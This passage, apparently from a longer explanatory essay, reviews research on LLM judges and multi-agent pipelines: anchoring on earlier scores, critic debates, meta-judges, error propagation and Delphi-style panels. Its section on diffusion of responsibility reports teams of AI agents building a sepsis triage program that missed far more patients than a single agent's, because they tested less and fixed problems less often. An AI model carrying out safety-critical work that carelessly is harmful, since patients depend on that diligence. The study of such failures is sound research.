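In the song experiment, agents saw how often others had recommended each option. In a pipeline, a judge may instead see the verdict of a single earlier judge. Suppose the pipe report fails with a score of 4, the drafting model adds the missing source, and a new judge receives the revised report along with the old score. The new judge should assess the report as it now stands. Anchoring occurs if the old score pulls the new one towards it.

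### An old score on a revised draft

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested this with eight models and 20 fixed texts, including summaries, stories and factual answers. The models scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, using three versions of the prompt:

- The first contained only the task, the text and the rubric.
- The second also described the text as a revision.
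- The third described it as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score.

The earlier score was a random number below the pass mark, because many pipelines reassess only rejected drafts. The texts never changed, so the number carried no information about them. The table shows how the results changed between the first prompt and the third. The whole experiment produced 185,271 valid evaluations.

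| Model | Change in average score | Change in acceptance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

The fall in score was statistically significant for every model except Llama 3.1 8B, and the two increases in acceptance could be due to chance. All eight models are now old, and the effect didn't depend on their size in any simple way. Scores for code reviews fell by only 0.05 on average, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for the other three types of text.

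In people, the size of an anchor matters. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite an experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The estimates were 25% when the wheel showed 10 and 45% when it showed 65. GPT-4.1 behaved differently when it scored one piece of creative writing. It gave the text a 5 when it saw no earlier score, but when it saw one, its score almost always began with a 4, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues call this response threshold-like because the presence of an earlier score mattered but its value hardly did.

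This pattern isn't general, though. Of three Llama models, only the smallest reproduced it, and only in part. When GPT-4.1 scored a summary, its score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score, which looks more like ordinary anchoring.

The design also can't show that the number itself caused the fall. The third prompt added an attempt number and rearranged the other details, so a fair test would need the same layout with an irrelevant number in place of the score. Every earlier score was a failing one, so the judges may have been responding to the news that a previous draft had failed, and the experiment doesn't show whether a high earlier score would raise the new one. The judges also weren't told that the score was random, so giving it some weight may have been reasonable.

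### Wrong labels and attempted remedies

Kapetanovic and colleagues also used 441 real items from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. People had labelled each item, and an older model had classified about half of them wrongly.

GPT-4.1 reassessed the 222 items that the older model had misclassified. It corrected 21.6% of them without seeing the older model's label and 11.3% when the label was shown. It repeated the older model's exact mistake on 65.8% of the items without the label and 81.5% with it. Most of the repeated mistakes were therefore errors the two models shared, and seeing the label increased the repetition rate by about 16 percentage points.

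The researchers replaced the older model's label with a wrong one on the 219 items it had classified correctly. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 items it had classified correctly without a label, it switched to the attached wrong label on 17. The test measures only the harm that old labels can do, because it never supplied a correct one.

Neither asking the model to assess each criterion step by step nor telling it to disregard earlier scores solved the problem. When these remedies were tested with scores, on a single summary, GPT-4.1's score fell by 0.43 with the ordinary prompt, 0.63 with the step-by-step prompt, and 0.46 with the instruction to disregard earlier scores. That instruction did stop the new score from rising and falling with the old one, but it didn't prevent the overall drop.

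The warning worked better on the messaging data. With the warning, GPT-4.1 was 74.4% accurate on the second group of items whether or not it saw a wrong label. But seeing the old label still reduced corrections in the first group from 29.7% to 22.5%. Leaving the old verdict out of the prompt is the only sure way to prevent the new judge from anchoring on it.

Verdicts on other items can have a similar effect. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), models approved or denied requests after seeing three past cases. Changing the recorded outcomes from "deny" to "approve", with everything else the same, raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate by 39 points. In four of the seven models, decisions shifted towards the recorded outcomes. Some designers use this effect deliberately. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes adding a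 scored example to the prompt so that a judge uses the scale more consistently.

### A judge and its critic

A judge may also see another model's verdict given in reply to its own. In *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a judge scored two answers and explained its scores. A critic then challenged the assessment and gave its own scores, and the judge could revise its verdict. This continued for three rounds.

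The study measured four biases by changing the prompt in a way that shouldn't affect the verdict:

- Position: the two answers swap places.
- Length: a longer version replaces one answer without making it much better.
- Bandwagon: the prompt adds that most people prefer one of the answers.
- Reasoning: the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict.

The consistency rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same:

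$$CR=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left(y_i=y_i^{\text{modified}}\right),$$

where $y_i$ is the verdict on item $i$ with the original prompt and $y_i^{\text{modified}}$ is the verdict with the changed one.

On one set of questions, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge gave the same verdict 77.2% of the time when the answers swapped places. After one round with GPT-4o-mini as the critic, this fell to 62.1%, and two more rounds raised it only to 64.2%. Across all pairs of models and all four biases, consistency fell by about 8 points in the first round and then hardly changed.

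Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but the measure can't distinguish bias from instability. Suppose the critic makes the judge reverse one verdict in six at random. If there are no ties, consistency will fall from 77.2% to

$$0.772\left(\tfrac{25}{36}+\tfrac{1}{36}\right)+0.228\times\tfrac{10}{36}\approx 0.621,$$

exactly the observed figure, even though the judge has become no fonder of the first or second answer. Running the same debate several times with the original prompt would show how much of the fall comes from instability.

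Some instability is likely, because the critic's instructions encouraged it to disagree, and such pressure can easily change a judge's verdict. In Dutta and Moharir's *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026), two older GPT models rarely changed their verdicts when asked neutrally to reconsider, but reversed about half of them when a challenge favoured the other answer.

The choice of critic also matters, and having a critic isn't harmful in itself. Ma and colleagues tried one they had altered internally so that the order of the answers couldn't affect it. After three rounds with this critic, GPT-4o-mini's position consistency was 83.1%, compared with 79.3% when it judged alone and 64.8% after three rounds with a copy of itself.

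### Selecting a verdict or writing a new one

Meta-judges changed their verdicts less. Ma and colleagues gave a meta-judge the verdicts and reasons of two to four judges, and had it select the best judgement or write its own. The meta-judge's consistency was on average 1.4 points lower than when the same model judged alone. The comparison with the critic is imperfect, because nobody told the judges in these groups to disagree.

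The study's introduction says that writing a new verdict reduces bias more than selecting an existing one. The study's test doesn't support this, since the two methods differed by only 0.4 points on average (p = 0.076). Groups of two judges did slightly worse than a single judge, while groups of four did about as well. The only significant improvement over a single judge was in position consistency, when the meta-judge wrote its own verdict after reading four others. This was one of 24 comparisons and was barely significant (p = 0.046), so it may be due to chance.

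A meta-judge could be very consistent and still often wrong, for example if it always selected the same judge's verdict. When the group included the model whose verdicts didn't depend on the order of the answers, meta-judges selected that model's verdict less often than they would have by choosing at random. They may have found the other models' explanations more persuasive, especially as those models were newer.

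A meta-judge that is free to write its own verdict may still copy another judge's. *Large Language Models as Automatic Annotators and Annotation Adjudicators* (2026) examined a model that settled differences between other models' labels for opinions in text. On a simpler task, it copied 94% of its labels from the other models. On a harder task, it copied 53%, combined parts of several labels in 14%, and included something no other model had proposed in 33%. The freedom to write a new verdict therefore seems to matter more on harder tasks.

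It also makes the choice of meta-judge more important. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang and colleagues had different models check and merge the same lists of faults. For two panels of open models, the choice of model changed the final score by more than 6 points. When the models instead moderated a discussion without seeing the work under review, the choice changed the score by only 2.6 to 3.7 points.

### When an earlier score is useful

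An earlier score can help a new judge if it is more accurate than the judge's own score or has different errors. Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, tested the most favourable case. Their models rated 98 health research papers from 1 to 4, with and without seeing the score that human specialists had given. Seeing it raised the accuracy of the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, from 63.9% to 84.4%. Accuracy was measured against those same specialist scores, so the result shows that judges can use a correct score but doesn't test whether earlier scores are usually correct.

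The models didn't simply copy the scores they were shown. When Preiss and Yang supplied every score from 1 to 4 in turn, the model's score matched the supplied one 32% of the time, compared with 25% for a judge that ignored the supplied scores.

The supplied score also affected the reasons the models gave. When it led a model to raise a rating that was too low, the new review usually mentioned more strengths and fewer weaknesses. When it led a model to lower one that was too high, the new review still covered only about a quarter of the weaknesses the specialists had raised. A judge can reach the right score without finding the right reasons. A rationale that a judge writes after seeing a score is also poor evidence that the score was right, because the score may have shaped the rationale.

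Even a useful score does harm if a pipeline counts it twice. Suppose judge A's score and judge B's own reading have independent errors with the same variance, $\sigma^2$. If B sees A's score and reports the average of the two, the variance falls to $\sigma^2/2$. If a program then averages A's score with B's, A's score gets three quarters of the weight, and the variance rises to

$$\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^2\sigma^2+\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^2\sigma^2=0.625\,\sigma^2.$$

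The second average makes the result worse, although it seems to draw on two opinions.

The same rule applies to the pipe report. The three judges gave it 8, 7 and 4. Suppose the meta-judge reads these scores, confirms that the cost figure is missing from the source, and gives the report a 5. The average of all four scores is 6, so the report passes. But the meta-judge has already taken the first three scores into account, so averaging them with its own counts them twice and gives less weight to its check of the source. The program should use the meta-judge's 5 alone, or the meta-judge could score the report before seeing the other scores and the program could average all four.

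*LLM-REVal* (2025) simulates a review process that has this risk. Three reviewers assess a paper and update their assessments after the author replies. A chair then reads the reviews and gives a rating. The final decision depends on the average score across these stages. A reviewer's first impression can affect that average through the original score, the updated score and the chair's rating.

### Scores, reasons or both?

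One possible compromise is to hide the scores and pass on only the reasons. *MMReview* (2025), a test of automated peer review, takes a similar approach by prompting the model acting as chair to focus on the quality of the comments and avoid relying on overall scores.

The best evidence suggests that hiding scores makes little difference when the reasons still reveal the verdict. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent models 118 machine-learning papers, each with four reviews. Three of the reviews were vague and opposed the conference's actual decision, while the fourth was detailed and supported it. A model acting as area chair read everything and made a recommendation, and another acting as programme chair then made the final decision.

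The final decision followed the vague majority 48% of the time, ranging from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 71% for GLM-5.3. Some of this agreement was independent of the reviews, because the models sometimes disagreed with the conference after reading only the paper. Reading the reviews raised that rate by an average of 17 percentage points. Removing every numerical score from the reviews barely changed the result.

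The quality of the reasons still mattered. When two detailed reviews opposed two vague ones, the models tended to follow the detailed side. But as the majority of vague reviews grew, it increasingly outweighed the models' own reading of the paper.

Telling the chairs to decide independently and not to count votes reduced agreement with the vague majority from 48% to 28%. The same instructions also made them less likely to follow a detailed majority that agreed with the conference (91% instead of 99%), so some of the change may be general resistance to reviewers. The second chair added little protection. With the ordinary prompt, its decision matched the first chair's recommendation in 933 of 944 cases, although both had read the same paper and reviews and would often have agreed anyway.

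Showing a judge other models' answers, without any scores, also has mixed effects. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had six judges rate the same answers with and without seeing replies from six supposed peers. On one set of questions, Mistral 7B gave higher ratings when the peers were right and lower ratings when they were wrong. Four other judges, including GPT-5.4-mini, did the opposite. This may be reasonable, because six correct replies can help a judge notice that the answer it is rating is wrong. The analysis doesn't account for whether the rated answer agreed with the peers, so it can't show which judges used the replies well.

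No study has compared, on the same items, showing a later judge nothing from the earlier assessment, only the score, only the reasons, or both. The best choice probably depends on what the later judge can check. For example, if an earlier judge remarked that the cost figure in the pipe report was missing from the source, a judge of the revised report can look for it, but an earlier score of 4 gives it nothing to verify. Guerra and colleagues suggest having a judge rate the work before seeing the other models' replies, then recording whether seeing them changes the rating. This requires two assessments of each item, but a program can safely combine the first score with others.

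## How do errors pass from one stage of a pipeline to the next?

A false fact from an earlier stage is harder for a judge to question than an earlier score, because the score is recognisable as someone's judgement while the false fact appears as part of the material. Later stages may build on the false fact, and the final reviewer may then read a polished, consistent report with nothing obviously wrong.

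### One false figure and four models

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) describes a pipeline that writes financial reports. A researcher model extracts figures from a company's filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns these into prose, and a reviewer checks the result. Each later model sees only the text from the one before it, so only the researcher sees the filings.

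In one example, the researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates that costs rose by 8.3%. The writer attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions. The reviewer finds the reasoning sound and approves the report.

The false figure is no longer linked to the filing. It now comes with a calculation, an explanation and an approval, but none of these is evidence for it. An 8.3% rise to $71.2 billion implies that costs were about $65.7 billion the year before. With the true figure, the analyst would have reported a 4% fall, and the writer would not have explained a rise that never happened.

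Singh and Pawar call the four forms of the error raw fact, derived, narrative and invisible. To measure how errors move between these forms, they inserted 346 false numbers into the researcher's output across 140 questions. GPT-4o then looked for suspicious claims without access to the filings. It flagged 72.0% of the false numbers in the researcher's text, 60.4% in the analyst's, 53.2% in the writer's and 50.9% in the reviewer's. Part of this decline is probably harmless, because later models dropped some of the false numbers, so GPT-4o could no longer flag them.

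In another test, Singh and Pawar added a check after each of the first three stages. A simple program compared the numbers with trusted values and passed corrections to the next model. The escape rate in the table is the share of the 346 false numbers that a check didn't catch. They treat this share as the probability that a false number reaches the next state undetected.

| State | Form of the error | Still present | Caught by the next check | Escape rate |
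|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw fact | A number in the researcher's notes | 96.8% | 75.4% | 24.6% |
| Derived | A change or ratio based on it | 70.2% | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Narrative | A statement in the report | 24.6% | 10.7% | 89.3% |
| Invisible | An approved conclusion | 16.2% | – | – |

The model is a Markov process, so a false number's chance of escaping a check depends only on the current state. Multiplying the three escape rates gives a prediction that 10.6% of false numbers will get past every check, but 23.1% did, because the later checks caught almost nothing that the first had missed.

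The 89.3% figure also understates how well the last check worked, because it counts false numbers that had already disappeared. Only 24.6% of all the false numbers were still in the text at that point, and the check caught 10.7% of the total, or about 43% of those that remained. On the same basis, the first check caught 78% and the second 74%. Checking becomes less effective along the chain, with most of the decline coming once the number is part of the prose.

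With all three checks, 16.2% of the false numbers reached the final report, compared with 60.7% without checks and 58.4% with one check at the end. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. I don't think the comparison supports this, because the check at the end could flag errors but not correct them. A fairer test would send the flagged report back for revision.

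### A simple model of a chain

A small calculation helps to separate the errors that a stage adds from those it inherits. The numbers here are invented. Suppose each of four stages introduces an error into a clean report 5% of the time and passes on an inherited error 90% of the time. If $e_k$ is the share of reports with an error after stage $k$, and $e_0=0$, then

$$e_k=0.05\,(1-e_{k-1})+0.9\,e_{k-1}.$$

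The error rate is 5% after the first stage, 9.3% after the second, 12.9% after the third and 15.9% after the fourth. If the last stage passes on only 30% of the errors it inherits, the final rate is

$$0.05\times0.871+0.3\times0.129\approx0.082,$$

or about 8%. With no such stage, a very long chain would approach an error rate of one third, at which point each stage adds as many errors as it removes.

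A reviewer can also introduce an error into correct work. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes this from passing on an error and from correcting one. Suppose the last stage passes on only 30% of inherited errors but introduces errors into 15% of clean reports. The final error rate is then 16.9%, slightly higher than with the original last stage.

### Predicting how a workflow responds to errors

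Real models don't pass on every kind of error equally, and many workflows branch or loop. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how each agent responds to errors separately and uses the results to predict how the whole workflow will respond. Its method, REPA, runs the workflow twice on the same question, once normally and once with an error inserted. Another model scores how much each agent's input and output changed, with separate scores for four kinds of error, including false facts and irrelevant content.

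For agent $v$, the local equations are

$$x_v^{\text{in}}=A_vf_v+\epsilon_v^{\text{in}},\qquad x_v^{\text{out}}=M_vx_v^{\text{in}}+\epsilon_v^{\text{out}}.$$

Here $f_v$ lists the inserted error and any changes in the earlier outputs that the agent reads. The matrix $A_v$ describes how these combine to change the agent's input, and $M_v$ describes how that change affects the agent's output. The $\epsilon$ terms are whatever the model leaves unexplained.

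REPA then combines the local responses into one map for the whole system:

$$\hat y=Gz,\qquad G=CTB.$$

The inserted error is $z$, and $\hat y$ is the predicted change in the final output. $B$ describes how the error enters the workflow, $T$ adds up its effects along every path between agents, and $C$ selects the final output.

Suppose there is only one kind of error, and that the analyst passes on 0.9 of any change in its input, the writer 0.8 and the reviewer 0.5. An error in the analyst's source then reaches the final report at $0.9\times0.8\times0.5=0.36$ of its original size. If the reviewer also reads the corrupted source, this second path adds 0.5, for a total of 0.86.

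Yu and colleagues tested REPA with three Qwen models in six workflows: a chain, parallel voting, debate, a hierarchy, a feedback loop and a mesh of connected agents. They compared its predictions with measured susceptibility, the size of the change in the final output relative to the inserted error. The rank correlation averaged 0.84, against 0.47 for a regression that predicted the final change directly from the inserted error.

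REPA is therefore good at ranking conditions by susceptibility, but it was only slightly better than the regression at predicting the size of a change (an average error of 0.23, against 0.25). Susceptibility isn't the probability of a wrong answer, and the method doesn't predict errors that agents introduce themselves. The model scoring the changes was also given information about the inserted error and instructed to ignore it, which may have affected its scores.

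When every agent that read the shared input received the same false information, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 points, depending on the model, compared with about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it. In the second case, the other agents still had a clean version of the input, so they had some basis for rejecting the error.

The loss of accuracy also depended on the workflow. When the shared input contained false information, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B, the oldest of the three models, fell from 38% to 8% in the mesh but only from 34% to 28% in the feedback loop.

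REPA can also help to decide where to add evidence. Giving retrieved documents to one agent selected by REPA raised accuracy by an average of 19 points over using no retrieved documents, and used 16% more tokens. Most of that gain may come from having evidence at all. A better test of the choice of stage is to compare this with giving the documents to the agents at the start. Using REPA's selection was more accurate on all three models and used fewer tokens. Giving the documents to every agent was more accurate than using REPA's selection on two of the three models, but used nearly twice as many tokens. Yu and colleagues didn't try giving the documents to one agent chosen at random, so it isn't clear how much REPA's selection contributed.

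### Do groups of models amplify errors?

Published answers range from a reduction of a third to a seventeenfold increase, largely because researchers use "amplification" for different quantities.

In *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), up to three models in turn wrote about topics such as DNA and the Roman Empire. Each saw the original prompt and all the earlier answers. Answers were given a hallucination score from 0 to 1, which rises with the amount of unsupported content. In chains of three, the score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last, so the amplification, which is the last score divided by the first, was 0.645.

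Accuracy fell too, from 78.9% to 76.9%. Jamshidi and colleagues tracked individual claims from one answer to the next and classified 54.6% as corrected or weakened, 21.3% as errors that persisted and 7.3% as errors that got worse. Another 15.2% were deletions or overcorrections, which probably explain the loss of accuracy. A later model can lower the hallucination score by removing true details along with false ones.

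The order of the models may explain part of the improvement. The average score for first answers equals GPT-5.3's average, and the average for third answers equals Llama's, so each model apparently always had the same position in the main test. When Jamshidi and colleagues tried other orders, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33, compared with 0.42 when it answered first. Revision therefore seems to help, but less than the main result implies.

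These chains also had two advantages over the financial pipeline. Every model saw the original prompt, and a model can check a claim about photosynthesis against what it learned in training, which it can't do for an unfamiliar number in a company filing.

The largest figures come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which compared single agents with several kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis and software engineering. In independent teams, agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs. In centralised teams, a coordinator assigned the work and checked the results. The paper reports that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised teams by a factor of 4.4.

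Kim and colleagues define this "trace-level" amplification as the extra computational work caused by failures of coordination, which they estimate from the tokens in the agents' records. It is not a ratio of error rates, since single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks and no team could fail even twice as often. The paper also reports the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, which is only about 1.1 to 1.3. Dividing the average failure rates gives 1.18 for independent teams and 1.01 for centralised ones.

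The figure of 17.2 is hard to interpret even as a measure of extra work, because the same paper reports no coordination failures in independent teams. We can also learn little from the comparison about panels that vote. The program that joined the independent agents' outputs never compared them, so correct answers could not outvote wrong ones.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites the same two figures alongside a theorem about a different quantity. If $n$ agents each handle one part of a task, each errs independently with probability $p$, and any error spoils the result, the team fails with probability

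$$1-(1-p)^n\le np.$$

The team's failure rate is therefore at most $n$ times that of a single agent. With four agents, each with a 5% error rate, the team fails 18.5% of the time, 3.7 times the single-agent rate. If a coordinator catches and corrects 75% of the agents' errors, the team's failure rate falls to 4.9%. This is a good reason to have a coordinator check each agent's work, but the benefit depends entirely on whether the coordinator finds the errors.

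### Why extra checkers may check less

Suppose one reviewer catches 70% of errors. Two reviewers who each work as hard as the first and miss errors independently would together catch 91%. But if each relies on the other and checks only half of the report, each catches 35%, and together they catch about 58%, which is fewer than the single reviewer caught. Two reviewers do better than one only if each still catches more than 45% of errors.

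People are less likely to act when others could act instead, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in teams of Claude models. In one task, the models built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They were told that the program should catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The data provided made it impossible to do both, so the models had to choose between safety and cost.

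A single agent usually chose more safely than a team of one manager and eight programmers when both used the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but 1 to 5 points for two less capable models.

Judging from the records of their work, the teams may have done worse because each programmer was responsible for one part and they less often tested the complete program on real data. They were also less likely to discover that it missed patients, or to try to fix the problem when they did. Across the five models, single agents caught on average 24.1 points more of the cases than teams did. After the researchers adjusted for testing, discovery and attempted fixes, the difference fell to 3.9 points, so these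 behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of it.

That is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility, but the adjustment can't prove that the behaviours caused the gap. A model identified these behaviours from the records with access to each program's final results, which could have influenced its labels. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same behaviours explained the gap less well. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap in that task, at 3 points, so more capable models don't always do worse in teams.

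Adding reviewers did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried separate reviewers, peer review among the programmers, and review by the manager. They also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped only in some cases, and telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety did not close the gap.

The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the whole system's safety, with permission to change any part of it, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. Together, these changes raised the share of cases caught on the sepsis task by 31.8 points over the ordinary team. Making one programmer responsible raised it by 26.4 points on its own, and the specification alone raised it by 15.2. The specification hardly changed how often teams tested the program, so it probably worked by making the programmers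 more cautious.

These teams were building software rather than judging reports, and all the models came from one developer, but the same problem could easily arise in a panel. If judge A checks the pipe report's structure, B its clarity and C its completeness, each may assume that another judge has checked the cost figure. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) also reports that models reason less independently once they face about two peers, even when the peers are simulated.

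### Where to put a check

In the four-stage example, a check helps more at the end than near the beginning, because an early check can't catch the errors that later stages add. The final error rate is 8.2% if the fourth stage passes on only 30% of the errors it inherits, and 13.8% if the second stage does so instead.

But this assumes that errors are equally easy to find at every stage. The late check loses its advantage if it misses more than about 73% of inherited errors, which could easily happen if the reviewer has no sources. An early check is also the better choice when most errors enter at the start, as all the inserted errors did in Singh and Pawar's experiment. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) analyses how to divide a limited number of checks among stages, but tests its theory only on synthetic data.

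A sensible default is to check important facts before another stage uses them in calculations or arguments, then check the finished report for new errors. Each fact should keep a link to its source so the final reviewer doesn't have to trace it. Singh and Pawar suggest that passing on structured data with citations might prevent much of the problem, but they didn't test this.

A check also needs its own evidence. The reviewer in the Boeing example could test only whether the report was consistent, and a false figure can be consistent with the conclusions that other models draw from it. More capable models can't fully make up for missing sources. Even when the false numbers were still in the researcher's notes, four models without the filings caught between 51% and 87% of them. False percentages were easier to spot than false dollar amounts, which often remained plausible.

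A judge without access to the sources may even prefer the less accurate reports. An evaluator that assessed only internal consistency gave an average of 3.93 out of 5 to reports from the pipeline with three checks, and 4.44 to reports from the pipeline with one check at the end. Yet 68.6% of the reports from the three-check pipeline contained none of the inserted errors, compared with 20.0% from the one-check pipeline. The evaluator could detect the gaps that corrections sometimes left in the text, but the false figures did not look wrong.

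The evidence must also come from a source the error hasn't reached. If the researcher's summary of the pipe report's sources contains the false cost figure, showing that summary to three more judges won't help, and their agreement will make the figure look better supported. At least one judge needs to open the cited document, and it should do so before seeing the earlier verdicts, which could anchor it. This judge should preferably be a different model from the one that wrote the summary, since a copy of that model is more likely to misread the document in the same way.

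## Do procedures designed for human panels work for language models?

Expert committees, examiners and grant panels have long faced similar problems, and the procedures people developed to limit them were designed for members who get tired, defer to seniors and remember what they said last time. Language models don't tire, and they have no rank unless a prompt gives them one. A program can run a hundred copies of a model, start each one with no memory of the others, and repeat a meeting with one detail changed. But different models make some of the same errors because of their training, and copies of one model behave alike in most ways. Procedures that control influence may therefore be easier to apply to models, while those that rely on members knowing different things may achieve less.

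| Procedure | Human failing it addresses | Do models have it? | Tried on models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging separate estimates | One person's estimate can be far off | Yes, and averaging leaves the errors they share | Often |
| Delphi method | Senior or forceful members sway the rest | Partly: they have no rank, but they do defer to peers | Yes, but with little evidence that the extra rounds help |
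| Blind double marking with a third marker | A marker is unusually strict, or follows the first mark | Yes | In part: many pipelines take a second look when judges disagree |
| Discussing and rescoring | Reviewers miss faults or use the scale differently | Yes | Yes, with mixed results |
| Averaging the agreed answers of small groups | In one large group, a mistake can spread to everyone | Yes | Yes: it helped mixed groups but not copies |

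### Averaging separate estimates

Averaging works when people's errors point in different directions. If $t$ is the true value and $\bar x$ is the average of $n$ estimates $x_i$, then

$$(\bar x-t)^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(x_i-t)^2-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(x_i-\bar x)^2.$$

The squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the spread of their estimates.

Suppose replacing a city's pipes will cost $50 million, and three people estimate $40 million, $55 million and $70 million. Their average estimate is $55 million, which has a squared error of 25. The individual estimates have an average squared error of 175 and a variance of 150. After seeing one another's numbers, the three change their estimates to $52 million, $55 million and $58 million. The average squared error of the individual estimates falls to 31 and their variance to 6, but the average estimate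 is still $55 million. The three look more reliable because they nearly agree, but the true cost is now outside the range of their estimates.

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports this pattern among 144 students in Zurich. In groups of 12, the students gave five estimates for each of six questions about Swiss geography and crime, and earned money for accuracy. Between estimates, they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates or nothing, depending on the question.

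Seeing other people's estimates greatly reduced the spread but did not significantly reduce the group's error. The true value ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, and people became more confident. The formula implies that individuals' estimates improved on average, since the spread fell while the group's error hardly changed. The main danger was therefore that someone would take the new agreement as a sign of accuracy.

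The result doesn't hold for every crowd. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. Whether influence helped depended on how centralised it was and on how the first estimates were distributed.

The type of average also affects accuracy. In the Zurich experiment, the ordinary mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first estimate in only 21.3% of cases, because a few guesses were enormous. Averaging the logarithms of the estimates raised this to 77.1%. For example, Switzerland had 184 inhabitants per square kilometre, and the mean estimate was 2,644, while the logarithmic average was 132.

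A program can guarantee that models make their estimates separately. But separate estimates can still share errors, which is why Kohli's nine judges provided only about two effective votes. Copies of one model often give similar answers, so their average may be hardly better than a single answer.

### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get the benefits of discussion without letting prominent panel members dominate. Experts first give separate estimates with reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates. They repeat the process until the estimates settle or a fixed number of rounds has passed.

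The evidence on people is fairly favourable to Delphi. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups beat the average of separate estimates in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two, but had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures. The Zurich experiment shows that anonymous feedback isn't enough by itself, since its participants saw anonymous numbers but no reasons.

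In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) ran the whole procedure with models. (This is Tobias Lorenz; Jan Lorenz led the Zurich experiment.) Five copies of a model played different experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and another model wrote the anonymous summary. A three-round human study usually takes three to four months, but with this version nobody has to convene a panel.

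The strongest results come from panels that gave only one round of estimates, so they don't test the feedback rounds. Lorenz and Fritz asked panels to predict how well AI agents would do on three cybersecurity tests. The predictions of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true results and were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. But each panel's prediction was simply an average of its members' estimates, and Lorenz and Fritz didn't compare it with a single estimate from the same model.

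The two-round tests compared models with human experts on questions that have no known answer. In estimates of the chance that criminals would succeed in developing malware with AI help, GPT-5.1's panel differed from one human panel by an average of 5.0 points, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points. This makes the model's estimates plausible but doesn't show that they are accurate.

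Giving copies of a model different roles produced little disagreement among them. In a study of ransomware, one measure of disagreement within the panel fell after feedback from 0.73 to 0.55 among people and from 0.49 to 0.19 among copies of Opus. Among copies of GPT-5.1, it started at only 0.10. In the malware study, replacing the varied experts with five identical "superforecasters" changed the average estimates by only 2 to 3 points.

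Copies of a model can also make a panel unreliable by misreading a question in the same way. One ransomware question listed both the share of victims who pay and the amount they pay. In each model's panel, four of the five members multiplied the two, although the question asked only for the amount. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake in the written reasons, and it was easy to correct because they could restart the panel. After they clarified the question and ran it again, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the human median.

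Delphi's anonymity does address a failing of language models. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) studied copies of a model that each saw one other copy's answer. When the answers differed, they measured how often a copy switched to the other's answer, minus how often it kept its own. Two copies are equally likely to be right, so this gap should be about zero. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on one knowledge test, the gap was 0.608. It fell to 0.024 when the prompt no longer identified which answer was the model's own.

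Reducing deference does not necessarily improve accuracy, though. If two copies of a model are equally likely to be right, one that always adopts the other's verdict is no less accurate on average. Anonymity probably matters more when a prompt describes one judge as an expert, or when judges can see which model family gave each verdict.

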